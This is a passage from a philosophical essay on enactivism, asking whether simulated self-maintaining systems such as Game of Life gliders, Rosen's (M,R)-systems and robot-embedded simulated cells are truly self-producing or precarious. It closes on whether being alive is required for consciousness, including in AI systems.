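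The metabolic models suggest an answer to the regress. A falling metabolism changes how the protocell swims, and no further process has to interpret the fall. But giving this answer means accepting that the mechanism is blind, so enactivists still have to answer the last of Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues' questions.

### Self-maintaining patterns

Other researchers look for self-production in patterns that nobody designed as cells. Their usual example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton invented by John Conway. Each square of its grid is either on or off. At each step, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off turns on if exactly three are. Every other square is off at the next step.

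A glider in the Game of Life is a pattern of five squares that are on. It returns to its original shape every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. At each step two of its squares turn off and two others turn on. According to *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020), the cognitive scientist Randall Beer analysed the glider, the block and the blinker and concluded that all three patterns are autopoietic. The off squares around a pattern count as its boundary, because the pattern cannot continue unless they are off.

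The block, a two-by-two square that never changes on an otherwise empty grid, makes this conclusion hard to accept. It qualifies as self-producing because each of its cells has three neighbours that are on, which keeps that cell on for the next step. If that is enough, self-production is common and not very interesting, and the enactivist objections depend much more on whether a system can fail and whether it regulates itself.

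Recent work has made more progress on failure. Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, extends Beer's analysis to automata in which each square responds to a larger neighbourhood, and then to an automaton in continuous space. Gaul derives a pattern's viability boundary from its organization by working out which surroundings the pattern survives and which destroy it. This partly answers Froese and Ziemke's complaint about imposed limits, since the programmer does not have to decide what counts as death. *Viability Space Decomposition* (2026) also concerns how to partition survival outcomes, for single agents and for groups.

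Researchers can locate a limit without building something that keeps away from it. *Exploring the Adaptive Behaviors of Particle Lenia* (2023) studies recovery from disturbance, but recovery alone doesn't show that a pattern is adaptive, because a marble in a bowl also returns to where it was. An adaptive pattern would have to distinguish a dangerous tendency from a harmless one and act on the difference. None of these later models clearly meets the 2009 criterion. The chemical cells build their boundaries but don't regulate themselves, and the protocell that steers by its metabolism relies on machinery it did not make.

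### Three ways for a glider to be fragile

In 2008, Di Paolo gave patterns in cellular automata as an example of closure without precariousness. Beer and Di Paolo (2023) return to the question in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, using the glider. They distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. They argue that the three differ in which aspects of a system its definition fixes from the outset and which emerge, and so may disintegrate without continual maintenance.

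To apply this to the glider, we can ask what could fall apart at each level. Systemic fragility concerns the whole pattern. Beer's *Autopoiesis and Enaction in the Game of Life* treats such patterns as networks of mutually supporting processes and maps how they respond to disturbances. The 24 squares around a glider have about 16.8 million possible on/off combinations, and more than 99% of these destroy it.

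Processual fragility concerns the separate processes that make up the pattern. If one of the glider's "on" squares stood alone on an empty grid, it would turn off at the next step, because it needs its neighbours to stay on. The "off" squares, however, would stay off without any glider nearby.

A living cell is thermodynamically fragile because none of its reactions can continue without a flow of energy and matter. In the ordinary Game of Life, the grid and its rule are fixed from the start, and an empty grid updates as reliably as a full one. To make a glider fragile in this way, one would have to change the game, for instance by making each update use up a fuel that could run out.

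Di Paolo's 2008 definition seems to require processual fragility, because its test is whether a process would run down without the rest of the network. Systemic fragility would be too weak a requirement, since a vase can break even though its parts do not sustain one another. On this reading, a glider is at least partly precarious.

But Di Paolo also held that precariousness is incompatible with functionalism, and the glider's processual fragility looks entirely functional. Any computer that runs Conway's rule will reproduce it, whatever the computer is made of. To maintain that precariousness and functionalism are incompatible, enactivists seem to need thermodynamic fragility as well. The simulated chemistries do not obviously provide it, because their membranes decay under a rule that the program applies without using any of the cell's resources.

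## Whether simulated self-production is real self-production

Enactivists disagree about whether a simulated cell is like a simulated rainstorm, which makes nothing wet, or like a program that adds two numbers, which really does add them. Froese and Ziemke call it a "contentious issue" whether a model of constitutive autonomy could itself be a real case of it, and leave it open. They use simulations as proofs of concept, as Varela did, and compare them to thought experiments whose consequences follow from the premises but are hard to see without running the program. In their view, only research with real chemicals deals with "actual instantiations". They add that natural agency may have material and energetic requirements as well as organizational ones.

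On this disagreement, Froese and Ziemke cite a few pages of *Mind in Life*. There Thompson discusses how the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen distinguished organisms from machines, and considers Bourgine and Stewart's model cell in light of Rosen's theory. If Rosen was right, no computer program can have the organization of a living thing. Thompson writes elsewhere in the book that nothing apparently rules out artificial autonomy, but this would then have to apply to artificial systems other than computer programs.

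A single case makes the positions easier to compare. Suppose Bourgine and Stewart's simulated sphere has a hole three pieces wide and 12 repair components left. The experimenter pauses the program, saves its state and copies the file to a second computer. A week later, both computers resume the program. Each sphere continues as if there had been no pause, and if both runs use the same sequence of random numbers, the two spheres close their holes, or fall apart, at the same step.

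### Rosen's argument from computability

Rosen used Aristotle's term "efficient cause" for whatever makes a thing, as opposed to the material that goes into it. In a bakery, flour is the material cause of a loaf and the baker is the efficient cause. A system is closed to efficient causation if it makes everything that does the making inside it. Rosen's model of such a system, the (M,R)-system (for metabolism and repair), has three makers:

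- **Metabolism**, f, turns raw materials a into products b, so f(a) = b.
- **Repair**, Φ, turns products into fresh metabolic machinery, so Φ(b) = f.
- **Replication**, β, turns that machinery into fresh repair machinery, so β(f) = Φ.

Something must also make β, or the system would depend on an outside maker. Rosen let the product b serve as β. If no two possible repair functions give the same result when applied to b, then b and f together determine Φ, so the system needs no fourth maker.

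Rosen's argument against machines then runs roughly as follows:

1. An organism is closed to efficient causation.
2. A machine has a single largest model, which contains everything one can know about it, and one can assemble this model from separate descriptions of its parts. This holds for Turing machines, the idealized computers that define what is computable.
3. In a closed system, no maker has a separate description. Describing f requires Φ, describing Φ requires β, and β depends on b, which f makes.
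4. So an organism is not a machine, and no Turing machine can capture its causal organization.

If autopoietic systems are a kind of (M,R)-system, the conclusion applies to them too. The paused sphere is computable, since the saved file, the rules and the random numbers determine everything it will do. On Rosen's view, it therefore lacks the closure of a living cell, however well it repairs its membrane.

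Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009) replied by writing closure to efficient causation as an expression in the λ-calculus, a formal language in which functions can take functions as inputs, including themselves. The λ-calculus routinely allows circular definitions, because for any G one can construct an X such that X = G(X). Turing machines can compute whatever the λ-calculus can, so they conclude that nothing in principle prevents a simulation of this kind of closure. They also suspect that closure does not capture everything relevant about life, and that a richer definition could create obstacles to computability.

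Adding time also turns the circle into a sequence that a computer can work through step by step. The repair machinery at one moment makes the metabolic machinery of the next. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2024), in *Closing the Loop*, add time in this way to a successor of Rosen's model and argue that the result captures autopoiesis, anticipation and adaptation.

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, share a more cautious form of Rosen's suspicion that life exceeds computation. They think that life and cognition may not be wholly algorithmic, but they point out that every proof of undecidability in physics relies on some form of infinity, such as unlimited precision, and that nature may not contain any. They also distinguish a process that can be modelled computationally from one that is a computation. An algorithm can describe how a Watt governor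 regulates a steam engine, but the governor works through its physical design rather than by running that algorithm.

This distinction limits what anyone can prove from computability. If Rosen was right, the simulated sphere is not even a faithful model of a cell. If he was wrong, a program can model a cell faithfully, but it doesn't follow that the model is a cell, just as a program that models planetary orbits contains no planets. A defender of Rosen can accept all this and still say that describing how a cell produces the conditions of its own existence is different from producing them. That seems right, but the argument no longer depends on the limits of Turing machines.

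Thompson also reports a more practical point from Howard Pattee. A cell's DNA specifies only the order of the amino acids in a protein. The protein then folds by physical law, without instructions, whereas a program has to compute the folding explicitly. Pattee therefore did not expect a complete simulation of such a system to work as quickly or reliably as the system itself. This is a reason to expect simulated cells to be slow and unreliable, but not to think they cannot produce themselves.

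### A boundary in physical space

Margaret Boden argued in 2000 that autopoiesis requires a physical unity, which rules out purely virtual life. Dorin's *Computer Based Life, Possibilities and Impossibilities* (1996) had already treated chemical autopoiesis in physical space as necessary and sufficient for life. Thompson's précis also describes organisms as physical realizations of a particular form of self-organization.

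Two membrane pieces that touch in the simulated space may be far apart in the computer's memory, and the operating system can move them without changing the sphere. When the experimenter carries the saved file to the second computer, the only physical boundary that moves with it is the disk's casing.

The definitions do not settle the question. Varela's numbered conditions require a unity in whatever domain the components exist in, and the simulated membrane marks off a unity in the simulated domain by keeping the repair components in. But in the summary he gave alongside those conditions, Varela referred to "a concrete unity in space and time". Dewhurst (2016), in *Computing Mechanisms and Autopoietic Systems*, prefers the looser reading. He sees a benefit in the criterion not automatically excluding non-organic systems, "or even non-physical" ones.

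Boden may well be right about autopoiesis in the strict sense, since Varela wanted to reserve that word for molecular systems. But Froese and Ziemke base their argument on constitutive autonomy, which also covers insect colonies, even though they have no membrane. To show that the sphere has no goals of its own, one would have to explain what a physical boundary contributes to having goals that another kind of boundary cannot.

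### Precariousness and the backup copy

Di Paolo's reason for rejecting functionalism might explain this. A functional description specifies what the parts of a system do and how they affect one another. Precariousness concerns what happens to the parts when the rest of the system stops working. A bacterium decays unless something prevents it, and no part of it has the function of causing that decay. The simulated sphere decays only because the program applies a decay rule at every step. When the program stops, both decay and repair stop, which is why the sphere was intact after a week.

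The pause alone proves little, because living things can also stop and start again. Laboratories keep bacteria frozen for years and then revive them. Di Paolo's own test for precariousness keeps the surrounding conditions the same, whereas a pause suspends every law of the simulated world at once. The fair test is to leave the program running and remove the reaction that makes the repair components. The membrane then falls apart, so the sphere is precarious by the standards of its own domain.

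Copying raises a different problem. Froese argued in 2017 that a meaningful perspective requires an individual that can die and whose existence is unique and irreplaceable. But if either of the two simulated spheres disintegrates, the experimenter can load the saved file to produce another just like it.

Even if someone could copy a bacterium molecule by molecule, the original would still have to feed itself, and the copy's survival would not keep it alive. If the bacterium had concerns before, it would presumably still have them. So being replaceable by an exact duplicate can't by itself deprive something of a point of view.

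Froese could reply that even if the original bacterium is duplicated, it remains a particular individual with its own continuous history of material exchange. It is harder to say what makes a resumed sphere the same individual as the one that paused, because both resumed spheres continue from the same state in the same way, and neither is a better candidate for the original.

In each run, a closed membrane is at risk. Nothing is at risk for the computer, which will go on applying the rules to scattered particles if the sphere disintegrates. The claim that something is at risk *for the sphere* assumes that the sphere is a real individual and not a pattern that an observer picks out on a screen. Even if that is granted, the sphere would have only the crudest norm, survival or destruction, because it is not adaptive.

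### The case for organization

Functionalists think that the right organization is enough in any domain. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that a simulated storm is no counterexample. Wetness depends on what a thing is made of, so a simulation does not reproduce it. Other properties depend only on the pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts, so anything with that pattern has them. Chalmers places consciousness in this second group. He also applies the view to virtual worlds, whose objects he regards as real things made of data.

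The functionalist can add that constitutive autonomy looks like a property of the second kind, since its definition doesn't specify a material. If the simulated processes really depend on one another, then the sphere is constitutively autonomous, even if we call it a model.

One can resist this by denying that the pattern is really in the computer. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue that to describe a physical system as computing, an observer must choose its states, its boundaries and an interpretation, and that the physical facts do not settle these choices. In Dewhurst's example, a device that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1 seems to compute the logical function AND. If we swap the labels 0 and 1, the same device seems to compute OR.

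Dewhurst instead concludes from the example that the device's two kinds of physical state can be told apart by how the device treats them, which swapping the labels does not change. Similarly, calling a simulated membrane piece "waste" would not change which stored values affect which others. Thompson grants that even in the study of organisms, what counts as a system depends partly on the investigator's interests, so enactivists cannot treat every such dependence as proof that self-production isn't real. They could still argue that a cell's membrane constrains the investigator's choice of system far more than anything in a computer's memory does.

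*Enactive autonomy in computational systems* (Villalobos and Dewhurst, 2017) is the most developed attempt to show that a computer can be autonomous in the enactivist sense. It considers a physical Turing machine, with a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and applies two tests that Thompson uses for the nervous system.

One test is closure, meaning that a system's outputs affect its later inputs. If a thermostat's sensor is in one house and its heater in another, the heater never affects the sensor. If both are in the same house, the sensor controls the heater and the heater affects the sensor through the air. A Turing machine that read from one tape and wrote on another would be open, like the first thermostat, but an ordinary one is closed because what it writes affects what it later reads.

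The other test of autonomy is self-determination, which requires that a system's own structure, not an outside instruction, determine how it responds. A Turing machine passes, as Maturana's tape recorder does, because a differently built machine would respond differently to the same 0 on the tape.

Villalobos and Dewhurst acknowledge that enactivists also require precariousness, and briefly suggest that someone could design a precarious Turing machine. Their argument shows that computation is compatible with closure. But a household thermostat also passes the closure test, and neither it nor the Turing machine produces its own parts. Villalobos and Dewhurst also say that enactivists may have other reasons, connected with subjective experience, for denying that cognitive systems are computers.

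### When the computer depends on the cell

Suppose the experimenter now makes the computer depend on the sphere. The easiest way is to add a program that cuts the power when the membrane breaks. This is only another rule like the one that deletes the game character, applied to the whole computer. Without the added program, the computer would keep running after the membrane broke.

A better way is to put the computer in a robot and let the simulated cell steer it. The robot burns whatever fuel it finds, and the cell receives raw material only when fuel comes in. If the cell steers badly, the power fails and the simulation stops.

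This robot resembles the microbe-powered EcoBot-II, which Froese and Ziemke contrast with a robot that recharges at a wall socket and just sits idle when its battery is empty. EcoBot-II is slightly more precarious because its microbes can die, but Froese and Ziemke agree with its designers that it is a "symbiosis" of microbes and robot rather than a case of metabolic self-production.

The designers' long-term aim was a robot that gets new energy only by interacting with its environment and does work that takes more energy than it started with. A robot could do both without ever making or repairing a part of itself. Likewise, the simulated cell helps keep its robot's computer running and the computer keeps the cell running, but neither makes the hardware. Froese and Ziemke suggest tightening the connection in EcoBot-II by letting the state of the microbes and the robot's controller affect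 each other.

A computer's ordinary working memory stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the machine has to renew it many times a second. If the power to renew the charges came only from fuel that the simulated cell had steered the robot to, the pattern that makes up the cell would disappear soon after the cell failed, without any rule to delete it. To pause the cell for a week, the experimenter would have to supply power from outside or copy the pattern somewhere safer, much as one has to freeze a bacterium to store it.

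This machine would have much of what Di Paolo asks for. Its charges would run down without the activity of the whole machine, and they would be part of that activity. An enactivist could still object that the machine only powers its chips, whereas a cell makes the enzymes that play the same role.

But if the machine did count as self-maintaining, that would not show that simulation is enough, because a pattern of electric charge would be persisting or vanishing, and such a pattern is as physical as a membrane. As the computer's existence comes to depend more on the simulated cell, the case becomes less one of mere simulation.

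Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, require a conscious subject to have autopoietic life, the activity by which a living thing maintains its own integrity against decay. They accept that AI systems, like all physical systems, need energy and have to get rid of waste, but energy use alone does not amount to autopoietic life. A data centre takes in energy and gives off heat, which someone might call a metabolism, but the electricity runs its processors without rebuilding them, and when one fails a technician replaces it. One could count the technicians and their employer as part of the system, and this larger system might then maintain itself. But it would be a company, and that would not make its goals those of the AI model running on its computers.

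Bekkers and Ciaunica's positive view is more controversial than this reply. They hold that experience is fundamental to reality and that autopoietic life is the necessary physical sign of a conscious subject. They answer the objection that a machine might have experiences without being alive by saying that such experiences would be so unrelated to ours that we would need another word for them. This seems to settle only how to use the word "consciousness", leaving open whether the machine would feel anything.

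### Being alive and being conscious

Real self-production would at most give an agent goals and, with adaptivity, sense-making, so a further argument is needed to connect life with experience. The neuroscientist Anil Seth offered one in 2025, proposing that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms and disputing that computation is sufficient for it. He connects experience with the brain's regulation of the body, which he traces down to metabolism. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories but would be more plausible in systems more like brains or living things.

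On Seth's view, we have little reason to suspect that the paused sphere has experiences, because it only computes what a metabolism would do. The robot whose memory depends on its own foraging is a slightly better candidate, but still a remote one. Bishop and Nasuto similarly hold that consciousness depends on "metabolically grounded" physical dynamics rather than abstract computation, but they leave open the possibility that something artificial could have such dynamics.

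A functionalist will reply that every creature we know to be conscious is alive, but also evolved and is made largely of carbon compounds, so we can't tell from these cases which shared features matter. Anyone defending the link with life has to say what metabolism contributes to experience. If it contributes self-regulation, a program might be able to reproduce that. If it contributes the physical turnover of matter and energy, a program that only represents the turnover will lack it, but the defender must then explain why feeling should depend on turnover as well as on regulation. Seth's proposal makes this dependence plausible but doesn't yet explain it.
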